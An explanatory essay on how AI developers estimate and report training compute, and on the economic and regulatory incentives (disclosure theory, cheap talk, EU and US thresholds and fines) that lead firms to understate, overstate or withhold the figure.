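# Why AI developers understate, overstate or blur their training compute

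## What is a training compute figure, and who gets to see it?

Training compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses to make an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The largest models take more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by twenty-five zeros. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024).

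People outside the company want the figure because models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and because the figure is roughly proportional to what the developer spent on computing. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Investors and job-seekers may take a large figure as a sign of strength, a small one can give a developer a reputation for efficiency, and rivals can use any accurate figure. So a developer may have reasons to make the figure look small, make it look large, or withhold it. Withholding it is common, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) call the reporting of training compute "an unusual practice among developers" in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre.

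FLOP measures an amount of computation and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures speed. Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used for training, has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 running at that speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

### Two ways to estimate it

Nobody reads training compute off a meter, and Heim and Koessler note that no standard method of measuring it exists. Developers and outsiders work with two estimates. One starts from the model's design:

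training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. Erben and colleagues explain where the 6 comes from. Running the model forwards on one token takes about two operations per parameter. Running it backwards, to work out how each parameter should change, takes about four. Multiplying the sum, about six, by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives the total number of operations.

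For example, GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. *AxoNN* (2021), a paper on software for training large models, gives GPT-3's training regime as 300 billion tokens. Its training compute is therefore 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to training compute. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) does the same calculation for an unnamed model with only 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens. The result is 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than GPT-3's total, even though the model has about a hundredth as many parameters.

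The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical top speed that the training job achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so the share is well below 100%. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as the typical range for language models, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on Nvidia's H100 chips.

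Utilisation is often the hardest input for an outsider to estimate. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 time. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the Commission gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The same chip-hours would give 2.6 × 10^23 at 20% utilisation and 7.9 × 10^23 at 60%. Chips also typically run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an outsider who guesses the wrong number format is off by a factor of two, on top of any error in utilisation.

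When the inputs are known, the two estimates are fairly close. Erben and colleagues found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 cases, and earlier work they cite found a factor of two at most. The Commission lets providers use any method that, in their best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30%. Estimates this rough are still precise enough to distinguish a 10^24 model from a 10^25 one.

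### Three quantities that go by the same name

The larger discrepancies come from what people choose to count. Three different quantities turn up in public discussion as a company's "compute":

- The final training run is the run, or runs, that produced the released model.
- R&D compute is everything that the developer spent on developing models, including experiments, data generation and runs that it abandoned.
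- Compute capacity is the stock of chips or electric power that the developer has available, whatever it uses them for. It is closer to a speed than to an amount.

Suppose a fictional developer, Alder, has 20,000 H100s. It rents out 16,000 of them or uses them to serve customers, and keeps the other 4,000 for research. One year, it uses those 4,000 for 60 days to train the model it releases, and for the rest of the year to run experiments, generate data and train models it never releases. Utilisation is 40% throughout.

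| Quantity | Alder's true figure | Impression it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP | A frugal developer, under the EU's 10^25 line |
| R&D compute | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP in the year | A research programme six times the size of the run |
| Compute capacity | 20,000 H100s | A heavyweight: at peak speed for a year, 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 76, and Alder has told no lies. (How large final runs really are as a share of R&D compute is an empirical matter, and a few developers have released enough to measure it.)

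Real capacity figures are just as hard to convert. OpenAI disclosed that it ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) converts that to roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents for research, training and serving users combined. No one can work out the size of a particular training run from that total without knowing the split. The capacity figure also presumably leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which Epoch AI thinks might add around 25%.

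Specialists disagree about what a training compute figure should include. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on a large body of general data. They argue that later fine-tuning usually adds around 1% and that developers repeat it too often to keep re-measuring. Erben and colleagues would count whatever directly updates the released model's parameters and ignore discarded branches, which they regard as contributing to general know-how. The European Commission goes further on private synthetic training data, saying that a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 should count the compute for all 100. But it leaves out exploratory research, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one.

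Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would include nearly all of that. They would count everything technical that the developer spends on a project, except work done only to reduce risks to society. They worry that developers will assign compute to any category that is exempt. Their example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the training of R1, a stronger model from which V3 learned. They call the figure misleadingly low but do not claim it was false.

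Whether a model crosses a legal threshold can depend on which compute is counted. Alder's final run is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP short of the 10^25 threshold. If about 4% of Alder's other R&D compute was used to generate private synthetic data for the released model, the model would exceed the threshold under the Commission's rules.

### Who receives the figure

Regulators can use the figure to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but it is easy to calculate and available before release. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk, the legal category that the 10^25 line belongs to. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, and it commits to protecting the trade secrets and confidential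 business information it obtains as a supervisor. A European regulator may therefore hold a careful figure for a model even if the developer has published nothing about it.

Export-control authorities care more about which chips a developer used, how many, and how it got them than about the compute total. Anyone who knows the total and the length of the training run can estimate how much hardware was used. The total can also matter directly. As Casper and colleagues point out, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 framework on AI diffusion used 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for controls on exporting a model's weights (its trained parameters). The authorities get some information confidentially through licence applications and some from public technical reports.

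Investors want to know whether the company can keep up and what it will cost, so they learn more from its total capacity and spending than from the compute used in any single run. OpenAI's published figures show its computing capacity roughly tripling each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 the year after that, but they don't include a FLOP figure for any model. In a private funding round, investors can also ask for details under a confidentiality agreement.

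Recruits ask the narrower question of how much compute they would have to work with. According to Epoch AI, Mark Zuckerberg promised researchers "industry-leading levels of compute" when he was hiring for Meta's superintelligence lab in 2025. A candidate may hear specifics in an interview, but the public got only that phrase.

Most customers buy on price and quality and have little use for a FLOP count, but a company that modifies someone else's model may need one. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that under the Commission's guidelines, such a company may take on a provider's duties if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The company needs the original figure to apply that test. According to the European Commission's published answers, the EU requires providers to prepare technical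 documentation for companies that build on their models and, on request, for the AI Office. But the guidelines also supply default thresholds for companies that cannot know or estimate the original compute, which suggests the Commission expects some companies not to have the figure.

Rivals have no legitimate way to get a developer's confidential figures, so they read what is public and estimate the rest. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI now uses that memo as one of its better sources on Anthropic.

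A developer who publishes a compute figure therefore cannot choose who sees it, so a figure that pleases investors also reaches regulators and competitors. In private, the developer can give each audience the quantity it asked for, and two honest answers may differ by a factor of ten or more.

### From silence to a false statement

A developer understates its training compute when it gives, or leads others to believe, a figure below the true one, and overstates it when that figure is above the true one. It blurs its training compute when it withholds the figure or words it so that it fits widely different amounts. Understating and overstating describe the direction of other people's error. The ways a developer can cause that error range widely along a scale.

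Alder's options range from saying nothing about its training compute to publishing a false figure. It can release its model without a figure, or announce only that it trained "on thousands of GPUs", which could describe a one-week run or a six-month one. It can also practise selective disclosure, publishing true figures that suit it and leaving out those that do not. For example, it might give 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP to a journalist who is writing about efficiency and not mention the 5.0 × 10^25, or it might publicize the 20,000 chips and let people assume that all of them were training the model. Finally, it can report 4 × 10^24 for a run that its own logs record as 8.2 × 10^24. Only this last option involves a false statement, although selective disclosure could leave readers with a larger error.

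Short of outright falsehood, the line between fair reporting and understating isn't sharp. Suppose Alder's hardware estimate is 8.2 × 10^24 and its parameter-based estimate is 1.4 times higher, an ordinary gap. That puts the higher estimate at 1.15 × 10^25, over the EU line. Reporting the lower number is fair if Alder trusts its hardware logs more, but it looks a lot like understating if Alder picked that number because it was lower. An outsider would see the same document either way. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which for Alder is 9.7 × 10^24, still just under the line.

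A low figure may come from a narrow definition or an ordinary measurement gap, or it may be accurate. Training methods keep improving, so a given level of ability takes less compute each year. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, specialised fine-tuning raised a small model's score on a standard test of school mathematics from 45% to 68%, using about 2% more compute.

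Outsiders can also miscalculate training compute. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for any given token, and the formula should count only those active parameters. For example, a model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. A critic who multiplies by all 600 billion gets 5.4 × 10^25 and may accuse the developer of hiding more than 90% of the training compute.

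Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator should look more closely at any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. That seems like a good reason to ask questions, but to conclude that the developer understated its compute, the regulator would still need to know the true amount, counted by the developer's own definition.

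## When does a developer gain from silence, vagueness or a false figure?

Economists have studied this kind of choice since the early 1980s, mostly with salesmen and company managers in mind. A seller knows something a buyer doesn't and decides how much to tell. Whether the seller gains by hiding it depends on whether the buyer can check a statement, what the seller loses by making it, and who else hears it.

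### If investors could check every figure

Suppose five developers trained their models with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Investors know the five amounts but not which developer used which, and they value a developer in proportion to its compute. They can check any published figure for free. If nobody publishes, investors value every developer as if it had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This undervalues the developers at 4 and 5, so they publish. The three silent developers now average 2, so the developer at 3 publishes as well, and then the developer at 2 does so for the same reason. Investors can then infer that the last developer used 1 × 10^25 FLOP, even if it publishes nothing.

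Economists call this process unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxed apples. The seller may withhold information but may not lie. The buyer knows that a box holds at most 100 apples, and can count them after the sale. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Vague wording therefore gains the seller nothing, and if the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist.

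Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report them precisely, describe them vaguely or withhold them. The buyer assumes the worst that the report allows, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. By that logic, investors who read "we trained on thousands of GPUs" should assume two thousand, the lowest number that fits.

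Both results hold only if the buyer can check what the seller reports. Milgrom points out that the buyer must also be able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." Someone reading a press release about an AI model can do neither, and may not know how many training runs the developer abandoned.

Grossman also considers qualities that are hard to verify, such as how well a car is built. The seller can then guarantee something the buyer will observe, such as that the car won't break down. AI developers have a rough substitute for such a guarantee, because customers can try the model themselves. A customer who can judge the model directly has little reason to think less of a developer for keeping its compute secret.

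A further problem is that audiences differ on what counts as "the worst". Grossman's buyers always want more apples, but an investor who wants scale would take silence to mean a small figure, while an equally sceptical regulator would take it to mean a large one. The developer at 5 × 10^25 might be eager to correct the investor and happy to leave the regulator uncertain, but both would see a published figure.

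Milgrom also analyses a version of his game in which the buyer can take in only a few of the seller's many pieces of data. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. Selective disclosure is similar to this. A headline about Alder, the fictional developer with 20,000 chips, has room for only one of its three true figures. A reader as sceptical as Milgrom's buyer would assume that Alder picked the most flattering one. But readers can assume this only if they know that the other figures exist, and many readers of technology news probably don't.

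Some evidence from environmental reporting suggests that a developer's gain from silence or vagueness depends partly on how much attention its audience pays. Work in Progress' *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016) describes a study of companies that published many minor environmental indicators while leaving out the important ones. The study's results suggest that scrutiny from civil society and the spread of transparency norms affect how likely companies are to report selectively in this way.

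### When publishing has a cost

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that a disclosure cost stops the unravelling. For a compute figure, that cost is what a developer loses because rivals or others can use the true number.

Let x be the value that investors would place on a developer if they knew its compute, and suppose that x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Publishing costs c, so a developer that publishes ends up with x − c. Investors value silent developers at the average for the group. If everyone below some threshold x* stays silent, that average is x*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

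x* − c = x*/2, so x* = 2c

At c = 0.2 the threshold is 0.4. The bottom 40% of developers stay silent, and investors value each of them at 0.2. A developer at 0.35 stays silent because it would keep only 0.15 after publishing. A developer at 0.6 publishes and keeps 0.4. If the cost is 0.5 or more, everyone stays silent, because investors then value each developer at 0.5 and even the best would keep no more than that by publishing. With no cost the threshold falls to zero and every developer publishes, which is Grossman's result.

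Investors in this example are right on average, so silence doesn't mislead them overall, and publishing only uses up money. At c = 0.2, 60% of developers pay 0.2 each to publish, which leaves the average developer with 0.38. If they all stayed silent, they would average 0.5. But an agreement to stay silent would be unstable, because any developer above 0.7 would gain by publishing.

According to Richarson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), Verrecchia found in 1983 that the more disclosure costs, the better the news generally has to be before a manager discloses it. Richarson also cites a 1990 paper in which Verrecchia found that the threshold for disclosure falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information does a firm more damage. Training compute is fairly imprecise information about a developer's worth, because some developers get much more ability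 out of each FLOP than others. Investors therefore can't infer very much from the total, and a developer loses less by withholding it.

AI developers probably don't all face the same cost of disclosure. In *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020) replace the assumption of an equal cost with one that grows with the gap between what managers and outsiders know. The leading AI developers might well face the highest cost, because rivals can learn more from the best model than from the tenth best.

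This could change what investors can infer from silence. Suppose, for illustration, that publishing costs 0.7 for the top fifth of developers and 0.2 for everyone else. The top fifth now stay silent, which raises the average value of the silent group to about 0.46, so everyone below about 0.66 does better by staying silent too. Only the developers between 0.66 and 0.8 publish, about 14% of the total. Investors can no longer treat silence as a sign of weakness, because they can't tell a silent developer with very little compute from a silent leader.

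Ronald Dye argued in 1985 that silence can also persist without a disclosure cost, because the audience may not know whether the manager has the information. With the same spread of values, if only half of developers know their own figure, informed developers with values below about 0.41 stay silent and pass for uninformed ones. If 90% know their figure, the threshold drops to about 0.24.

This explanation seems weak for a final training run, because the developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, and everyone else knows it has this information. The explanation is more plausible for R&D compute, because the company may never have added up the compute used in experiments and failed runs. It could also apply to a company that modified someone else's model without learning how much compute the original took.

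### When nobody can check

Grossman, Milgrom and Verrecchia all rule out lying. But a chief executive can tell an interviewer that the next model took an enormous amount of compute, whether or not it did. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, meaning that it can be made freely and listeners cannot check it. If every developer would make the same claim to a given audience whatever the truth, that audience should ignore it.

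Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, modelled a speaker who makes the same claim to two audiences with different interests. The speaker knows which of two situations is real, each audience acts on what it believes, and the speaker's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the two audiences.

Suppose a developer's compute is either high or low. Investors reward developers whose compute they think is high, and a regulator imposes extra duties on those developers. The figures below show how much a developer gains or loses when others think its compute is high rather than low.

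| True compute | With investors | With the regulator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | +6 | −4 | +2 |
| Low | +2 | −4 | −2 |

Both kinds of developer gain by claiming high compute in a private meeting with investors, so the investors learn nothing. In a private meeting with the regulator, both save 4 by claiming low compute, so the regulator learns nothing either. In a public statement, the high-compute developer gains 2 overall by saying "high", but the low-compute developer would lose 2 overall by saying it, so it says "low". Both tell the truth, and both audiences can believe them. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

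The example depends on the high-compute developer gaining more from investors than the low-compute one. That might be realistic if a developer with a large research programme can use new money well, while a small one that poses as large soon disappoints its backers. If both gained 6, they would make the same public claim, so nobody should believe it.

Public statements also carry information only when the regulatory burden on a developer believed to have used high compute is between 2 and 6. If the burden were only 1, both developers would publicly claim high compute, and if it were 7, both would claim low. Tightening regulation could therefore first make public claims about compute more honest and then make them worthless again.

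The second audience can be a rival instead of a regulator. Farrell and Gibbons discuss a company whose statements reach both investors and a competitor deciding whether to enter its market. The competitor can learn something from the company's public statements if the company cares more about investors. But if the company cares more about keeping the competitor out, investors find its public statements less credible than they would find private ones.

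A developer may prefer to say nothing even when an honest public statement would be credible. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion. While the boss says nothing, both may stay with the firm in the hope of getting it, but naming the winner would drive the other away. For the two developers above, the value of silence depends on what each audience assumes when the developer says nothing. Here zero means that both audiences treat the developer as low-compute.

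| What the developer does | High-compute developer | Low-compute developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth in public and both audiences believe it | +2 | 0 |
| Stays silent; investors assume high, regulator assumes low | +6 | +2 |
| Stays silent; both assume high | +2 | −2 |
| Stays silent; both assume low | 0 | 0 |
| Stays silent; investors assume low, regulator assumes high | −4 | −4 |

Silence is by far a developer's best choice if investors assume it used a lot of compute and the regulator assumes it used little. Investors and regulators can reasonably act differently on the same evidence because they fear different mistakes. An investor may worry most about missing the next leading company, and a regulator may be unable to impose duties without some proof. If investors instead assume little compute and the regulator assumes a lot, the developer has a strong reason to speak.

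Real compute figures can take many values, not just high or low, and some of the conclusions depend on the model's set-up. Farrell and Gibbons note that when a quantity can take any value on a scale, a speaker with something to gain can at most credibly convey the range it lies in. A developer may therefore have to be somewhat vague to be believed. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (2011) extends a model of this kind to several audiences and confirms that public talk can be informative when private talk cannot. But McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found cases with three kinds of speaker in which only private talk was informative. These results don't justify treating public statements about compute as more honest in general.

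People seem to respond to a second audience. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov ran the game in a laboratory and found that adding a listener changed the communication between the speaker and the original listener. Speakers also conveyed more information in games where theory allows honest talk than in games where it doesn't. But the subjects had no company reputation to protect, and Farrell and Gibbons also leave reputation out of their model.

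Cheap talk is also a poor description of figures with legal effects. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of inventory accounting in the 1970s. When prices are rising, a company that assumes it sells its newest stock first reports higher costs and lower profits, and usually pays less tax. Many companies nevertheless assumed they sold their oldest stock first, which puzzled economists. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that these companies wanted to show investors high profits, but don't count this as cheap talk because the tax bill depended directly on the reported profit, whatever the tax authority believed.

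Reporting training compute above a legal threshold can trigger duties for a developer. A narrow count may save the developer regulatory work, but it may also make the developer look smaller to investors.

What about an outright false figure? Nobody gains from lying in these examples, because the audience either has good reason to believe the speaker or ignores the claim. A lie pays only if someone believes more than they should. Even then, the developer has to compare it with the best true statement available:

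extra gain from the false figure > chance of detection × penalty

The penalty for a false figure includes lost trust as well as fines. A developer has less need to lie when it has enough room to choose a definition. Alder's true figure for its final run, for example, is already below the EU's 10^25 line, so a false one would add risk and bring little extra benefit. A developer whose total exceeds the line under every defensible count would be more tempted to lie, because no true figure would put it below.

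### Firms that exaggerate and firms that play down

The models above take each audience's influence as given, but a study of environmental claims shows that it can change with a company's circumstances. In *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, Kim and Lyon (2015) compared companies' claims with their actual performance to study both exaggeration and "brownwashing", their term for undue modesty about an environmental record. Growth in output, deregulation, and low profits under deregulation all significantly affected whether a company tended to exaggerate or understate its record.

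*Brownwashing*, a University of Michigan news summary of the research, reports that growing companies and those seeking regulatory approval for new projects were more likely to exaggerate their environmental record. Electric utilities with low profits were more likely to play theirs down in deregulated states, but not in regulated ones, where market pressure was weaker. Lyon's explanation is that green projects often cost money and the market may punish a company for them. He concludes that companies "communicate based on who's watching them most closely".

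An AI developer's spending on compute could work much the same way. Investors might admire a huge training run while they are looking for growth and resent it once they start worrying about losses. The company would then have reason to boast about its compute one year and play it down the next, even if the amount hadn't changed.

Kim and Lyon's results are correlations, so growing utilities may have differed from the others in ways that also affected what they claimed. Kim and Lyon could also compare the claims with a record of actual performance, which outsiders rarely have for training compute. The lack of such a record may make misleading claims about compute more common, since Kim and Lyon found that outside scrutiny weakened the effects of growth and profits.

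### What each explanation predicts

If unravelling were the main force, nearly every developer would publish its compute, and the few that didn't would have figures that disappoint the audience they care about most. Disclosure should also spread as outside checking gets easier. Widespread silence from developers who could easily prove a flattering figure would be evidence against this explanation.

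Verrecchia's model predicts that developers publish less when rivals can make more use of the figure. It also predicts delay, because the cost of disclosure can fall over time and the threshold for disclosing falls with it, as Zhu notes in slides on Verrecchia's 1983 paper. A developer mainly worried about rivals should therefore be more willing to disclose the compute of an old model than of its newest one. If the leaders have the most to lose, they should be among those that stay silent, and most published figures should come from developers behind them.

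Under Dye's explanation, silence should be most common for quantities that a developer plausibly never added up, such as the compute spent on failed experiments, and rare for the compute used in final training runs.

Farrell and Gibbons's model predicts that claims nobody can check are mostly worthless when a developer's rewards come mainly from one audience, and that a developer keeps quiet when investors and regulators already assume what suits it. A new legal threshold should make developers more willing to appear to use little compute, unless they gain more from impressing investors. Kim and Lyon's findings suggest that the same company would give large figures while raising money for growth and modest ones when its backers start to worry about costs.

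The timing of disclosures can help separate these explanations. Counting silent developers would help little, because several of the explanations would lead to silence. A developer that withholds a figure at launch and publishes it two years later was probably worried about rivals. If a developer stops publishing compute figures just as a regulatory threshold takes effect, regulation is the more likely reason, unless competition also intensified at the time.

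## How much does a developer gain by appearing to be below a regulatory threshold?

A small difference in reported training compute can be expensive if it crosses a regulatory threshold. In the EU, a company whose model took 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train mostly has to do paperwork. At 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, it must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any serious risks it finds and report incidents. A developer that appears to be below the threshold saves at most the cost of these extra duties, and may save much less because the Commission can impose them on the developer of a powerful model whatever its training compute.

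### What crossing each line triggers

The EU has two training-compute thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, not the AI Act itself. A model trained with more compute than that normally counts as "general-purpose" if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the provider must then draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

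This lower threshold is only indicative. In one of the Commission's examples, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules. The guidelines also cover a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP if, exceptionally, it can do a wide range of tasks well. So a low figure doesn't guarantee that a developer escapes these duties.

The Act sets the upper threshold at 10^25 FLOP. As the law stood on 27 July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that any model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The provider then takes on heavier duties, such as evaluating the model under Article 55, which includes adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make it misbehave). Above the threshold, developers who release their models under free and open-source licences also lose their exemption from the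 documentation duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*.

The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. A developer that understates the compute used to train an obviously powerful model might therefore face the same duties anyway.

The thresholds in the United States are higher, and states now set them. The table lists the main ones, along with a federal rule that no longer applies.

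| Rule | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23 FLOP | None | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Report with each new model, incident reports; for large companies, a published safety framework |
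| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million for the main duties | Published safety framework, incident reports |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Reports to the federal government on models and their safety tests |

While Executive Order 14110 was still in force, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* how much a developer would have to spend to reach these thresholds. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, then added 50% for failures and bugs. His estimate was about $10 million of computing for 10^25 FLOP and $104 million for 10^26. Many companies had spent $10 million on one training run, but few had spent $104 million. Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies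 than it expected.

### How a revenue test changes the gain

California's SB 53 applies its lighter duties to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It adds the heavier duties if the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A company below 10^26 FLOP has neither set of duties, whatever its revenue.

Suppose the lighter duties cost $0.5 million a year for any developer above the compute threshold, and the heavier ones add $4 million if its revenue also exceeds $500 million. Two developers each train a model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The one with $100 million in revenue would save $0.5 million a year by appearing to be below it, while the one with $5 billion would save $4.5 million with the same false figure. If the smaller developer's revenue grew past $500 million, its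 potential saving would rise ninefold, even though its compute hadn't changed.

A company that wants to avoid the heavier duties would probably find it easier to understate compute than revenue. Auditors and tax authorities check revenue, and accountants agree on how to count it, which isn't true of training compute. But a company with billions in revenue attracts attention, and few people would believe its best model was small.

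### What the regulator learns in confidence

A developer that doesn't publish its training compute may still have to report it to a regulator. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it, so it may have to do so before training ends. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the notification must include the compute estimate and the method used to produce it.

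The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, can request technical documentation that also covers training compute, training time and energy consumption, as Prighter's *Annex XI* shows. The AI Office must keep this documentation confidential, and none of these provisions requires the developer to publish the compute figure.

The public will learn a little about training compute from the list of systemic-risk models that the Commission has to publish. A model's presence on the list suggests that it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but the Commission may instead have designated it for its capabilities. Readers also can't tell from the list whether a model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP or 10^27.

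A developer that publishes nothing about its compute therefore breaks none of these rules, but one that crosses the threshold without giving notice breaches a legal duty. Giving the Commission a false figure is a separate offence, because the European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Those fines cover negligence as well as intent, so developers also have a reason to avoid careless estimates.

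California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to file a compute figure with the state, so a company that wrongly treats itself as below the 10^26 FLOP threshold can skip its duties under the law without giving anyone a false number.

### When would a false figure pay?

Suppose a developer's model is over the EU's 10^25 threshold and the extra duties would cost €5 million. Leaving aside reputation, the developer would break even by reporting a figure below the threshold if the chance of being caught equaled the cost avoided divided by the fine. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €2 billion in turnover, the maximum is €60 million, so the break-even chance is 5/60, or about 8%. For a company with €50 million in turnover, 3% is only €1.5 million, so the maximum is €15 million and the break-even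 chance is 5/15, or about 33%.

| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Break-even chance at the maximum | Break-even chance at a fifth of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €15 million | 33% | Pays even if caught |
| €500 million | €15 million | 33% | Pays even if caught |
| €2 billion | €60 million | 8% | 42% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | 0.8% | 4% |

The last column matters because the Commission won't necessarily impose the maximum fine. It has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can then reduce, cancel or increase it. A company with €50 million in turnover that expected a fine of €3 million would have a net gain of €2 million even if it were certain to be caught.

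That overstates the temptation. If the Commission catches the developer, the developer presumably still has to carry out the duties, so it pays the €5 million as well as the fine. With the maximum fine, the chance of being caught at which the gamble breaks even then falls from 8% to 7.7% for the larger company and from 33% to 25% for the smaller one. A €15 million fine would also take 30% of the smaller company's annual turnover and might bankrupt it, so its managers may refuse a gamble that looks profitable on average. These figures also leave out the customers and the regulator's trust that any company could lose.

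The €5 million compliance cost is also an assumption, and the real cost probably varies between developers. A large developer that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities might need to spend very little more to comply. For a small developer that has to hire its first safety team, €5 million could be about half of what it spent on computing for the model, by Clark's estimate.

The expected fine was much lower for the first year. The EU's duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the rules became enforceable only in August 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). During that year, a developer had to weigh the €5 million mainly against the risk to its reputation and the chance that the Commission would later examine what it had done.

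California's fines look weak by comparison. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so the company that saved $4.5 million in the earlier example could pay four maximum penalties and still keep $500,000. A developer there would gain by appearing to be below the threshold unless it worried about repeated violations, lawsuits or public embarrassment.

### Why the temptation is greatest near the line

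A developer that appears to be below the threshold saves the same €5 million whether its model took 1.2 × 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to train, but a false figure is much easier to defend for the model that used less compute.

The developer at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP used about 8.4 million chip-hours if its H100s ran at 40% utilisation. Suppose it reports 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP instead. The AI Office may be able to estimate the chip-hours roughly from the energy consumption and training time in the developer's documentation, but the developer can explain the lower total by claiming 30% utilisation. That is well inside the 20–60% range that Erben and colleagues give as typical. A developer at 10^26 FLOP that also reported 0.9 × 10^25 would have to claim 3.6% utilisation, which is too low to be credible.

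If the chance of being caught were 3% for the first developer and 50% for the second, and each had €2 billion in turnover, their expected fines would be €1.8 million and €30 million. Only the first would save money by giving a false figure.

But developers near the threshold also have the best alternatives to lying. The Commission allows a 30% margin in estimates, so a developer whose true figure is as high as 1.4 × 10^25 could honestly arrive at an estimate just under the threshold.

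The developer could also train with slightly less compute. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes the usual rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in compute improves performance by about the same amount. By that rule, cutting a run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP would give up about 8% of the improvement from a tenfold increase, and would save roughly $2 million in computing at Clark's prices. Many developers would presumably accept a slightly weaker model to avoid the duties and the risk of a fine.

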